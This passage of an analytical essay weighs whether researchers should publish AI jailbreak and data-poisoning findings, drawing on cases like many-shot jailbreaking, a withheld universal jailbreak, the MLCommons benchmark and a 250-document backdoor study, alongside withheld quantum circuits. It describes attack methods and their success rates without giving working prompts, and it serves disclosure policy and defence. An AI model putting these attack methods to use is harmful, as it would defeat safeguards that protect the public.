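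The third row is less encouraging. Two years after Anthropic's warning, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reported that a related attack still worked on GPT-5.4, even though the older GPT-5.2 had resisted it. The attack uses examples in the prompt to draw the model into continuing a pattern. The researchers gave OpenAI the full details first, then argued, as Zou's group had, that hiding the method would bring little security and publishing it would help defenders. Their paper appeared in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they could no longer count on the two quiet years that followed Anthropic's 2024 warning.

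Automatic attacks have improved too. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes a small open-weight model that writes jailbreaks for larger ones. These jailbreaks achieved 53% of the harmful goals tested on GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automatic method. GPT-5 came out two years after Zou's paper. The strings that Zou's group printed had probably stopped working long before then, as the group expected, but the broad approach of building an attack on a small open model and using it on a closed one still worked.

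### What publication contributed

Zou and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, credit their paper with a "gold rush" of research on both jailbreaking and defence, and report more than 400 citations within a year. They have an interest in saying so, since the account appears on the website of Gray Swan, a security company that some of them founded. Citations also measure only the amount of research that followed, and much of it was presumably the repetitive kind that Rando complains about.

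Rando does credit the original attack with giving defenders a useful shared test, and one paper was enough to provide it. In 2025, researchers still used the attack to test new defences and ignored its many slightly better successors.

Published attacks also let outsiders compare developers. Without them, FAR.AI could hardly have shown how far Grok 4.5 lagged behind Fable 5. Although attackers can read the same papers, such comparisons may be the most valuable result of early publication, because a company whose model does badly in public has a reason to spend money on the problem.

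There is little evidence that publication produced the fixes. Tests by both FAR.AI and AISI suggest that developers' investment is the main reason some models resist known attacks better than others. Publication may have prompted some of that investment, but so may private reports, the developers' own tests and fear of regulation.

Rando is also sceptical that the progress goes deep. In the ICLR Blogposts version of his post, he responds to the objection that "we might actually be making progress". He agrees that products have become more robust, but thinks most of the gain comes from surrounding the model with other components that outsiders cannot inspect, and that someone can still break every system. Zou's group and Anthropic had hoped for a better understanding of the weakness itself, but there is less sign of that. Although this hardly matters to ordinary users, it matters for open-weight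 models because attackers can run them without the surrounding components.

The public record does not show when the fixes arrived. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that companies constantly update closed models, often without reporting the changes, so outsiders cannot reproduce old results or date a repair. Anthropic said in April 2024 that it had protected its own systems against many-shot jailbreaking, but it did not name the rivals it had briefed, and there is no public account of what they did next. If they acted on the private briefing, publication added little to their defences.

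The harm is just as hard to trace. A developer that bans an account can read the prompts but cannot see where the user learned them, and criminals do not disclose it. Nobody can therefore say how many attacks since 2023 relied on a technique from a paper, or how many of those would have happened anyway. The harm was probably small until 2026 because the models had modest abilities, which supports the decisions that Zou's group and Anthropic made. More capable models have been available since then, and some of the same families of attack still work on them.

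Developers could settle part of this by publishing when they first learned of each well-known attack, whether they learned from a private report or a paper, and when their models began to resist it. Comparing companies that had received a private warning with those that had not would then show how much faster a public paper brings a fix.

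## The case for judging disclosure by expected future models

Researchers who published early were counting on defenders to have a fix before models became dangerous. The future-model test makes no such bet. It judges a disclosure by the harm the technique could do with the models expected while it still works, so it often favours withholding a technique that does little harm today. The argument for it has four premises:

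1. Nobody can undo a publication.
2. The technique will still work on later models.
3. Those models will be able to do serious harm.
4. Withholding the technique slows attackers more than it slows defenders.

The evidence on fine-tuning and adaptive jailbreaks suggests that some techniques keep working on newer models, and models that are dangerous at hacking already exist. Most of the disagreement is about whether withholding a technique hurts attackers more than defenders. It doesn't if attackers find the technique themselves, or if defenders need a public paper before they can build a fix.

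### The value of waiting

A researcher who withholds a jailbreak in January can still publish it in June, after seeing what the next models can do, but a published jailbreak can't be withdrawn. Waiting therefore has value when new information is expected, and Wasil and colleagues advise taking this asymmetry into account in decisions under deep uncertainty.

But waiting can also leave too little time for a public effort to find a fix. Suppose that effort would need 18 months and dangerous models are 20 months away. If the researcher waits six months before publishing, the fix will come four months too late. Waiting a few weeks therefore does little harm, but a longer wait makes sense mainly while a developer is making progress on a fix in private.

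Waiting also works only if everyone who has the finding waits. The least cautious member of a group tends to decide for all of them, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". Wasil and colleagues apply this idea to AI development, where the least careful tenth of developers may be the most likely to release dangerous systems. It also applies to disclosure. If five teams hold the same technique and each independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. A team that wants to publish when others have kept quiet therefore has some reason to doubt its own judgement. But a cautious team may achieve little by waiting if a careless one has the same finding.

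### How far ahead researchers have to see

Forecasts of AI capability vary so much that the future-model test could seem to justify any decision, from withholding nearly everything if one expects rapid progress to publishing nearly everything if one expects a plateau. METR's growth estimate is so uncertain that, even over one year, a 16-hour time horizon could grow to anywhere from 77 to 170 hours. AISI's testers also misjudged when a model would solve their hardest simulated network.

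Judging disclosure by current models still requires forecasting, because publishing early relies on a guess about when the fix and the dangerous models will arrive.

The researcher also needs to forecast models only for as long as the technique is likely to keep working. Suppose dangerous models could arrive at any time between 6 and 24 months from now. A technique with a half-life of 12 months has a 71% chance of still working at 6 months and a 25% chance at 24, so the danger is substantial on either forecast. With a half-life of two months, the chances are 13% and 0.02%, so the danger is substantial only if the early forecast is right. Nobody has measured these half-lives, though, so the researcher's estimate of how long the technique will last may be less reliable than the forecast about models.

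Forecasts are probably most dependable for open-weight models, because the abilities of closed models indicate what open ones will later be able to do. If Haigh is right that open models will match Astra's cyber ability during 2027, a researcher with a new way to defeat protections in open-weight models has to look only about a year ahead to anticipate models with cyber ability that OpenAI classes as Critical.

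### Attacks on a machine that does not exist

Quantum computing provides a precedent in which all the harm lies in the future. Web traffic, electronic passports and cryptocurrencies rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which ordinary computers cannot feasibly break. A large enough quantum computer could break it with Shor's algorithm, but no such machine exists. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory.

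In March 2026, Google and its collaborators announced a much lower estimate of the resources the attack would take. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) calculated that 1,200 logical qubits would be enough to break a key. They expected a suitable machine to need fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, and to finish within minutes.

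Google's researchers had previously published such work in full, but this time they withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations the quantum computer would carry out. Instead, they released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check a claim without learning the secret behind it. The proof showed that they had a circuit of the stated size that correctly performed the attack's most computationally demanding step on about 9,000 random inputs. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) add that Google consulted the US government beforehand, and they urge other research teams to withhold such details too.

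Their reasoning is close to the future-model test. Defenders need to know how many resources the attack would take, because they might put off preparing if the estimate is too high. They don't need the circuits, because the fix is to switch to existing kinds of cryptography that resist quantum attack. But the switch will take years, and Google's own target is 2029. Babbush and colleagues point out that security researchers often wait longer than the usual few months to publish when a flaw is hard to fix.

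Some of the damage may be impossible to fix. More than 1.7 million bitcoin are held in an old type of address, and if the keys are lost, no one can move the coins to safer cryptography. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded cannot be fixed either.

Critics judged the secrecy by today's machines. The Russian security magazine Xakep reports in *Google* (2026) that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, found the researchers' fears exaggerated because the algorithm needs a computer nobody has built. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at first more sympathetic. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he compares the decision to that of Frisch and Peierls, the physicists who worked out in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed and did not publish it. The security specialists he most respects disagreed and told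 him that, after decades of experience, "the answer is that you publish".

Both sides had to act without knowing when a code-breaking quantum computer would arrive. Craig Gidney of Google, who found the improved method, put the chance of one arriving within years at more than 10% but not more than 50%. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he says that a 10% chance is enough to act on for anyone whose job is security. Aaronson similarly thinks that humility about forecasts means assuming that a quantum computer's useful applications will come late and its codebreaking early.

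This is a reasonable reply to the objection about forecasts, as long as caution has little downside. Replacing cryptography is expensive, but it leaves everyone with working security even if a quantum computer that could break the old cryptography is never built. Withholding research, by contrast, gives defenders nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

### Rediscovery within two months

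Soon afterward, on 1 June, Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a design nearly the same size as the circuits Google had kept secret, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). He also released the code. His design uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time.

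Gidney congratulated him and said he had not expected the secret to last the year. His group had described the key idea four months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. He thinks such secrecy will generally fail, because announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He adds that criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten, and concludes, "We should just publish openly."

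The dates fit his account. Gidney found the improvement around the middle of 2025, and no one published a match in the roughly nine months before the announcement. Someone published one two months after it. This is only one case, and the group's other paper came out late in those nine months, so it may have helped more than the announcement did. But Google could have avoided drawing attention only by saying nothing, which would have left defenders without the new cost estimate.

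The company Eigen Labs used the software that Google had released for checking its proof to launch a public contest on 30 May, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to shrink the circuit. By 26 July, the best entry's qubit count multiplied by its Toffoli gate count was less than half of Google's figure. Long and colleagues treat this comparison as context, because the two groups set up the problem and counted resources differently.

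The contest provides evidence for both sides. Its participants built on Schrottenloher's paper and on earlier work by Gidney's group, so open publication did reduce the resources the attack needs, as Google had feared. But Long and colleagues published their circuits because they want people to assess the risk accurately and move to new cryptography in time. One of them, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, had also co-authored the Google paper that withheld its circuits.

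AI may make rediscovery even easier. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits and a separate program checked and scored them. On seven of eight tasks, the resulting circuits used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best known designs. On the eighth, the models found a new design for modular inversion, an operation that earlier versions of the elliptic-curve attack relied on. Google's checking software had provided the same sort of automatic scoring for the contest. Long and colleagues say they cannot tell from their records how much the AI agents contributed, because nobody ran the contest without them.

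A jailbreak is probably easier to rediscover than a quantum circuit. Gidney calls quantum computing a tiny field, while anyone with an account can try to break a chatbot, and a judge model can score the attempts automatically. However, Schrottenloher is a specialist who published what he found, so his success shows that other experts could find the method but is weaker evidence that criminals would have.

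### When withholding is safer

A small calculation shows how rediscovery and the prospect of a fix combine. The probabilities in it are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real technique. Assume that harm follows if attackers hold the technique and no fix exists when a dangerous model arrives. Publishing gives attackers the technique for certain. If it is withheld, they have it only if they rediscover it. Let F be the chance of a fix in time after publication, W the chance of a fix in time if the researcher withholds the technique, and R the chance that attackers rediscover it. Then:

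risk if published = 1 − F

risk if withheld = R × (1 − W)

Suppose publishing brings a fix with probability F = 0.8, so the risk of publishing is 0.2. If withholding leaves a 0.5 chance of rediscovery and a fix still comes with probability W = 0.3, the risk of withholding is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so publishing is safer. For an open-weight model that can't be fixed, F and W are both zero. Publishing then carries a risk of 1.0 and withholding a risk of 0.5, so withholding is safer. The table adds three variations.

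| Case | F | W | R | Risk if published | Risk if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, public work finds the fix | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Same, but rediscovery is unlikely | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Same as the first, but private work usually finds the fix | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Open weights, no fix possible | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Open weights, rediscovery nearly certain | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

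A disclosure decision must consider future models, but it also depends on whether a fix is possible, whether the fix needs public work, and how likely rediscovery is. In all five cases, the model that would make the technique dangerous does not exist yet, so somebody who considered only the harm done with current models would publish every time. A policy of withholding whatever could become dangerous later would mean withholding all five, which would be wrong in the first case.

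With the fix probabilities in the first case, publishing is safer whenever the chance of rediscovery is above about 29%. The evidence falls on both sides of that threshold. In RAND's data on software exploits, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile each year. At that rate it would take more than five years to reach 29%, so withholding would be safer if dangerous models were two years away. The quantum circuits, however, lasted only two months before rediscovery. A researcher therefore has to judge whether a new jailbreak is more like the exploits or the circuits, and a simple one that exploits a known weakness is surely closer to the circuits.

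In the quantum case, defenders could replace the cryptography without seeing the circuits, so publication would not help with the fix, and F and W were about equal. In this calculation, withholding then can't carry a higher risk than publishing, but its advantage disappears as R approaches 1. Google's choice was defensible on that basis but turned out to gain very little.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

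- It treats one secret rediscovery as being as harmful as publication to everyone. In the first case, withholding becomes safer if attackers who find the technique alone would do less than about 57% of the harm that would follow from publishing it. This seems quite likely for a technique that ordinary criminals could use but not invent. A well-funded group that saves its discovery for a stronger model could do more damage than its size suggests.
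- It counts a fix that arrives a month late as no fix at all, although that fix would still end the harm on a closed model.
- It assumes that rediscovery and private fixes are independent. A technique that attackers find easily is one that developers' own testers will probably find too, which makes withholding somewhat safer than the formula suggests.
- It ignores the free baseline, so the open-weight rows apply only to a method that unlocks something attackers cannot already get.
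- It leaves out other benefits of publication, such as public comparisons between developers, and it allows only two choices where a researcher has more.

### Leaving the knowledge with a few companies

If researchers stop publishing attacks, the companies that build the strongest models will know the most about those models' weaknesses. Wasil and colleagues admit that badly designed secrecy could shut out independent researchers who would otherwise find flaws. Their case for restricting information about building AI also assumes that the leading developers are fairly responsible. If those developers aren't, concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable.

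Withheld results are also harder for outsiders to check. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited errors in Google's code to forge a proof of a better circuit that it did not have. Google corrected the errors, and its scientific claims still stood. But Google could have made the same mistake about its own circuits, and outsiders could not have inspected them directly because Google had withheld them.

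A company with a secret also chooses which dangers to warn people about. According to Xakep, Brian LaMacchia, who led Microsoft's move to quantum-resistant cryptography, complained that Google had concentrated on cryptocurrencies and neglected far more widely used systems, such as the encryption behind websites. An AI developer could likewise report weaknesses in its rivals' models more readily than weaknesses in its own.

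A public body such as AISI could hold findings for everyone, since it already tests models with their safeguards switched off and has no product to protect. It could share them with small developers as well as large ones. This would help developers who want to fix a weakness, though DeepSeek left a public jailbreak unblocked. Academics who want to invent a defence would not benefit unless the body let some of them see the attack.

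### What a strict rule would forbid

A strict version of the future-model test would stop researchers from publishing any technique that some later model might make dangerous. Almost every attack paper would fail it, including those behind FAR.AI's leaderboard and the 2023 paper from Zou's group. Researchers were still using the attack from that 2023 paper to test defences in 2025.

Under the rule, researchers would also keep quiet about broken defences. If Qi and others had not published their attack on the tamper-resistant safeguards from Tamirisa's group, an open-weight developer might have relied on those safeguards and released a more dangerous model. Releasing weights is as irreversible as publishing an attack. Keeping quiet about the failure would have protected few people, since hardly anyone used models with that defence.

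A narrower rule considers only the harm that publication adds. A technique would fail this rule if it gives attackers something they can't already get, will probably still work when models are more dangerous, and is hard to rediscover, and if publishing it wouldn't speed up a fix. Another variation on a well-known role-play jailbreak would pass. An inexpensive method for restoring dangerous knowledge that a developer had filtered out of an open-weight model would probably fail.

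The automated attack that Zou's group published in 2023 is a harder case. The group doubted that the attack could be fully fixed, which makes F low and publication risky. But it also believed that others would have found the method, which puts R close to 1 and makes withholding nearly as risky. Releasing the code did little extra harm if the group was right about rediscovery, but if the chance of rediscovery was nearer one half, the doubts about a fix were a good reason to hold the code back.

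## Releasing a finding without the working technique

Zou's group could have described its attack without releasing the code. Many researchers publish only part of their work, most often by leaving the working prompt out of an otherwise complete paper. How much this protects anyone depends on what an attacker can still do with the rest of the paper once the next model is released.

### Four parts of a finding

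A paper about an attack can tell readers that a weakness exists, what kind of weakness it is, how large its measured effect is, and how to reproduce it exactly with an artefact such as a prompt, a dataset or a program. Anthropic's work on many-shot jailbreaking reports that long prompts can get past refusals, that the weakness comes from in-context learning, and that its effect follows a power law. The artefact in this case is the set of invented examples.

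A legislator deciding whether to require safeguards needs to know that the weakness exists and how large the effect is, but does not need the prompt. The developer of an affected model needs the full details, because it must reproduce the attack to test a fix. Academics developing a defence need to know the kind of weakness, and usually need some working examples to test against.

| Part | Who needs it | What it gives attackers now | What it gives them on later models |
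|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Policymakers, the public | A reason to look | A reason to look again |
| Kind | Developers, researchers working on defences | A starting point | Often most of the technique |
| Measured effect | Policymakers, customers, researchers | A guide to the easiest targets | Little, because the figures go out of date |
| Artefact | Affected developers, auditors | A working attack | Little for most prompts, more for a program that writes prompts |

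An attack artefact, such as a prompt, usually does most of its harm soon after publication, unless it is a program that attackers can rerun with a better model. Withholding the prompt therefore removes the part of the finding that would have gone out of date first. Knowledge of the kind of weakness stays useful longest, and researchers need it most to build a general defence.

### When the description is enough

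Redaction protects most when the prompt took skill to write and the description does not help anyone write another. It protects little against many-shot jailbreaking, which a competent reader could reproduce from a one-sentence description. The study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* is similar, because a style of writing, rather than one particular prompt, got past safeguards across 25 models. The prompt that Fang's group withheld was also easy to replace once people knew that such an agent worked.

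The earlier calculation of risk can include partial release. Let q be the chance that attackers rebuild or rediscover the technique after reading the redacted paper, and let G be the chance that a fix arrives in time. G is probably a little lower than F, the chance after full publication, because some defenders lack the details. Then:

risk if partly published = q × (1 − G)

Partial release is safer than full publication when q is below (1 − F)/(1 − G). If F is 0.8, as before, and G is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.67. A redacted paper that leaves attackers a 55% chance of having the technique carries a risk of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for full publication. If the chance is 90%, the risk is 0.27, and redaction has made things worse by slowing defenders more than attackers. (These probabilities are as illustrative as the earlier ones.)

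If the researcher privately gives the full details to everyone who could build a fix, G rises to about F and the threshold rises to 1. Partial release is then no riskier than full publication, however easily attackers can rebuild the technique. Redaction therefore depends on having a good way to give defenders the withheld details.

### A universal jailbreak published without its prompt

In September 2025, a researcher was preparing to release a tool that generates realistic records of AI agents misbehaving, which developers can use to train monitoring systems. Two or three hours of changes turned one of the tool's prompts into a universal jailbreak. Within about three days, the researcher had confirmed that it worked on three of the four frontier models tried, with no changes between models.

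The researcher later tested it with 179 harmful requests on 23 models from seven companies. On the nine most vulnerable models, an automated judge gave its highest score to the answers for 84% to 100% of the requests. A biologist at SecureBio who reviewed some of the biology answers found that parts were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but also found extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects.

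The researcher's 2026 account gives the success rate for each model and names the broad methods that the prompt combines, but leaves out the prompt itself and how the methods fit together. The researcher also removed components one at a time and measured the effect, but identified them only by number. Removing one cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, while removing another made little difference on any model. Readers who knew which components these were could skip much of the trial and error, so the numbering avoids an attention hazard, just as withholding the prompt avoids a data hazard.

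The researcher gave four reasons for publishing this much. Other people had already documented every method in the prompt. Publishing the results would inform developers and the public quickly and widely. The prompt, which the researcher considered the main hazard, would stay private. And the researcher had spent months reporting it to every affected company that had a way to receive reports.

The first reason seems sound, because describing well-known methods teaches attackers little about this kind of weakness. Another jailbreaker had independently found a similar prompt, so rediscovery was likely. On Gemini 3.1 Pro with its reasoning turned down, the researcher's prompt got full answers to 26 of 29 hacking requests, but FAR.AI estimates that a skilled attacker could find another universal jailbreak for that model for a few hundred dollars. Keeping the prompt private would have hindered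 such an attacker less than someone who could only copy and paste.

This prompt also lasted longer than most. It worked in September 2025 and still succeeded on 34% of all test requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20% of those to Kimi K3, both released later. With reasoning on, those rates fell to 25% and zero. The prompt's durability made withholding it more useful than withholding one that developers would have blocked within weeks.

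Publishing the success rates also carried a risk, which the researcher acknowledged, because attackers can use them to find the models easiest to attack. But customers and legislators can also use them to see that some companies had stopped the attack entirely while others had not. After the private reports, some developers had fixed the weakness, but others kept releasing new models without dealing with it. Public comparison may be the only remaining way to put pressure on those companies.

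### MLCommons' release rules

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, weighed the same drawbacks more formally in October 2026. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with jailbreaks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Across eleven kinds of harm, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% with jailbreaks.

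Their rules distinguish releases that only document a weakness from those that also reduce the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. A decision about release should take into account how severe the weakness is, whether the attack transfers to other models, whether attackers can use it at scale, and whether anyone can patch the weakness. Maple and colleagues consider the danger greatest for attacks that transfer, scale or work on open-weight models.

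They also treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm, not its typical harm. This is close to the future-model test, but they do not say how far ahead to look or whether "transferability" includes models that do not exist yet. They also do not say how much weight each factor gets, so two people could apply the rules to the same finding and reach different answers.

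The choices they made are more specific than the rules:

| Published | Withheld, but open to approved auditors and researchers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and its loss of safety under attack | Each model's results for a particular kind of harm or attack |
| Results for each kind of harm, averaged over all models | The prompts, templates and code |
| Results for each category of attack, averaged over all models | Which attacks represent each category |
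| The classification of attacks and the scoring rules | The judge models and their settings |

For weapons of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than the averaged results, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialist knowledge holds attackers back. It scrutinised child sexual exploitation just as closely, but plans to publish results for each model later because child-safety experts said these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

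MLCommons withholds results for individual models partly to prevent harm, but also because it cannot yet put a proper margin of error on them. The automated judge still makes too many errors, and the benchmark has only 24 starting prompts for each kind of harm. MLCommons adopted a member's suggestion not to publish such sensitive results without a margin of error. Keeping the prompts secret also stops developers from training their models to pass the test, which would raise scores without making the models safer.

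Outsiders can find it hard to tell these reasons apart. Withholding each model's weapons results also protects less than it seems to. All eight models are open-weight, so an attacker can download them and try public jailbreaks on each. A customer who wants to know which model is worst at refusing weapons requests is less likely to do that work. Withholding the prompts makes more sense, and Maple and colleagues let authorised reviewers examine them. One member organisation has already reviewed the attack code.

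### A finding with nothing to redact

Sometimes the new part of a finding is the measurement. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker puts documents on the web in the hope that a developer will include them in a model's training data. The documents can teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

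Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) tested this by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

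For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. One earlier study had used 0.1%, which for a model of that size would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length. As models grow, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents, but they make up a smaller share of the data that a defender has to search. If the pattern continues, a successful attack would compromise increasingly capable models.

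Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Continued training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had introduced it.

Leaving out the artefact would have achieved nothing, because the kind of attack was already public and a backdoor that produces gibberish is nearly harmless. The new finding was that the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow with the size of the model, and the three organisations could not publish that finding without giving the number.

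Anthropic acknowledged that the result might encourage attackers and gave three reasons for releasing it. Defenders have an advantage, because attackers must choose their documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. Defenders should also not be caught unprepared by an attack they had thought impossible. And attackers gain little, since they are limited by getting any document into the training data, not by producing enough of them. An attacker sure of getting one page in could make it longer. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* gives its reason as raising awareness and prompting other developers to protect their models.

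The first reason is the strongest, because it makes F fairly high. A developer can still filter its data and test its model before release. Many organisations train models on web text, so a private warning would have missed some of them. The third reason is less convincing, because somebody who believed that the attack needed 155,000 documents might not have tried it, but might try it after learning that 250 are enough.

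Anthropic says it does not know whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful backdoors, which earlier work found harder to create. Today's frontier models are far larger. That uncertainty was another reason to publish, since other groups can test the pattern only if they know about it.

### Bounties and non-disclosure agreements

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can often report it only to the developer. For jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biology, the main route is a bounty programme, in which a company pays people for finding ways past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its own biology bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

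Both programmes require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

A restriction without an end date is unusual in computer security. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details publicly with defenders after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, unless it sees a compelling security reason to wait.

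Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks for hacking. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), anyone can report one for Fable 5 without signing an agreement. Reporters may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers. The company pays nothing for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the reporting channel after the government acted against Fable 5.

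An accurate answer about a pathogen remains dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced it, while a software flaw usually becomes much less useful after a patch. This difference justifies keeping the harmful answers secret, but not forbidding a researcher to say, a year after the fix, that the jailbreak existed and how well it worked.

Most other developers offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on reporting buttons inside its products, which let a user complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical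 weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### How private channels bury findings

A private report helps the public only if the company acts on it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe several reasons why it might not. The company decides how severe the reported problem is, often using criteria that outsiders can't see. Admitting that somebody found a universal jailbreak also hurts the company's reputation. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could later help people who sue the company for negligence, which gives the company a reason not to reply.

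Non-disclosure agreements make such inaction harder to see. They can also keep a warning from other companies, because it is unclear whether somebody who reports a jailbreak to one developer may then report it to another whose model has the same weakness. Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are the most likely to exploit a lasting weakness, so these agreements may most hinder the most important reports. Researchers who won't sign may post their jailbreaks publicly instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, somebody might sell a jailbreak on a black market.

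The current agreements keep jailbreaks from becoming public before a fix, but they do not separate the technique itself from the rest of the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both have an interest in better treatment for people who report jailbreaks, propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers.

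Releasing a finding without the working technique would be less safe for a new kind of weakness, because a fix on one model may leave the same weakness in others and in the next release. A general description could then give an attacker most of what they need. How long such a finding stays unpublished should depend on whether other developers have a defence, as well as on whether the first developer has blocked the reported prompt.

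Developers can also warn one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information of this kind under an agreement the Forum brokered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement, since outsiders cannot tell whether a warning given to one company reaches the others. The agreement does not bind developers outside the Forum.

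### An independent clearing house

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would accept reports all year and grade them by a common standard. It would warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, then give the developers limited time to fix the problem. It would then help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund that the developers finance, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to fix them.

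The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software security since 1988. It takes reports of flaws, coordinates fixes among the affected companies and publishes advisories. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the Center's existing process. It still relies on developers choosing to respond. For hacking, Anthropic's draft severity scale or the Forum's framework could serve as the common standard. Maple and colleagues report that MLCommons has contributed to an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to disclose such findings responsibly.

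A clearing house might be most useful for its statistics. If it recorded dates, it could estimate how long jailbreaks last and how much publication speeds up a fix. But its large collection of working attacks would make it a target for thieves and intelligence services. It could reduce that risk by deleting prompts that no longer work on any current model.

If a jailbreak family still had no fix when the deadline passed, the clearing house would have to decide which parts of the finding to release. It could keep the prompt private but publish the weakness's existence and measured effect, which would keep some pressure on the developers. Whether to disclose the kind of weakness is a harder decision, because academics need that information to work on a defence and attackers can use it against the next model. Approved researchers could study it under controlled access like that MLCommons gives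 its auditors, but this would exclude anyone the clearing house did not know to approve.
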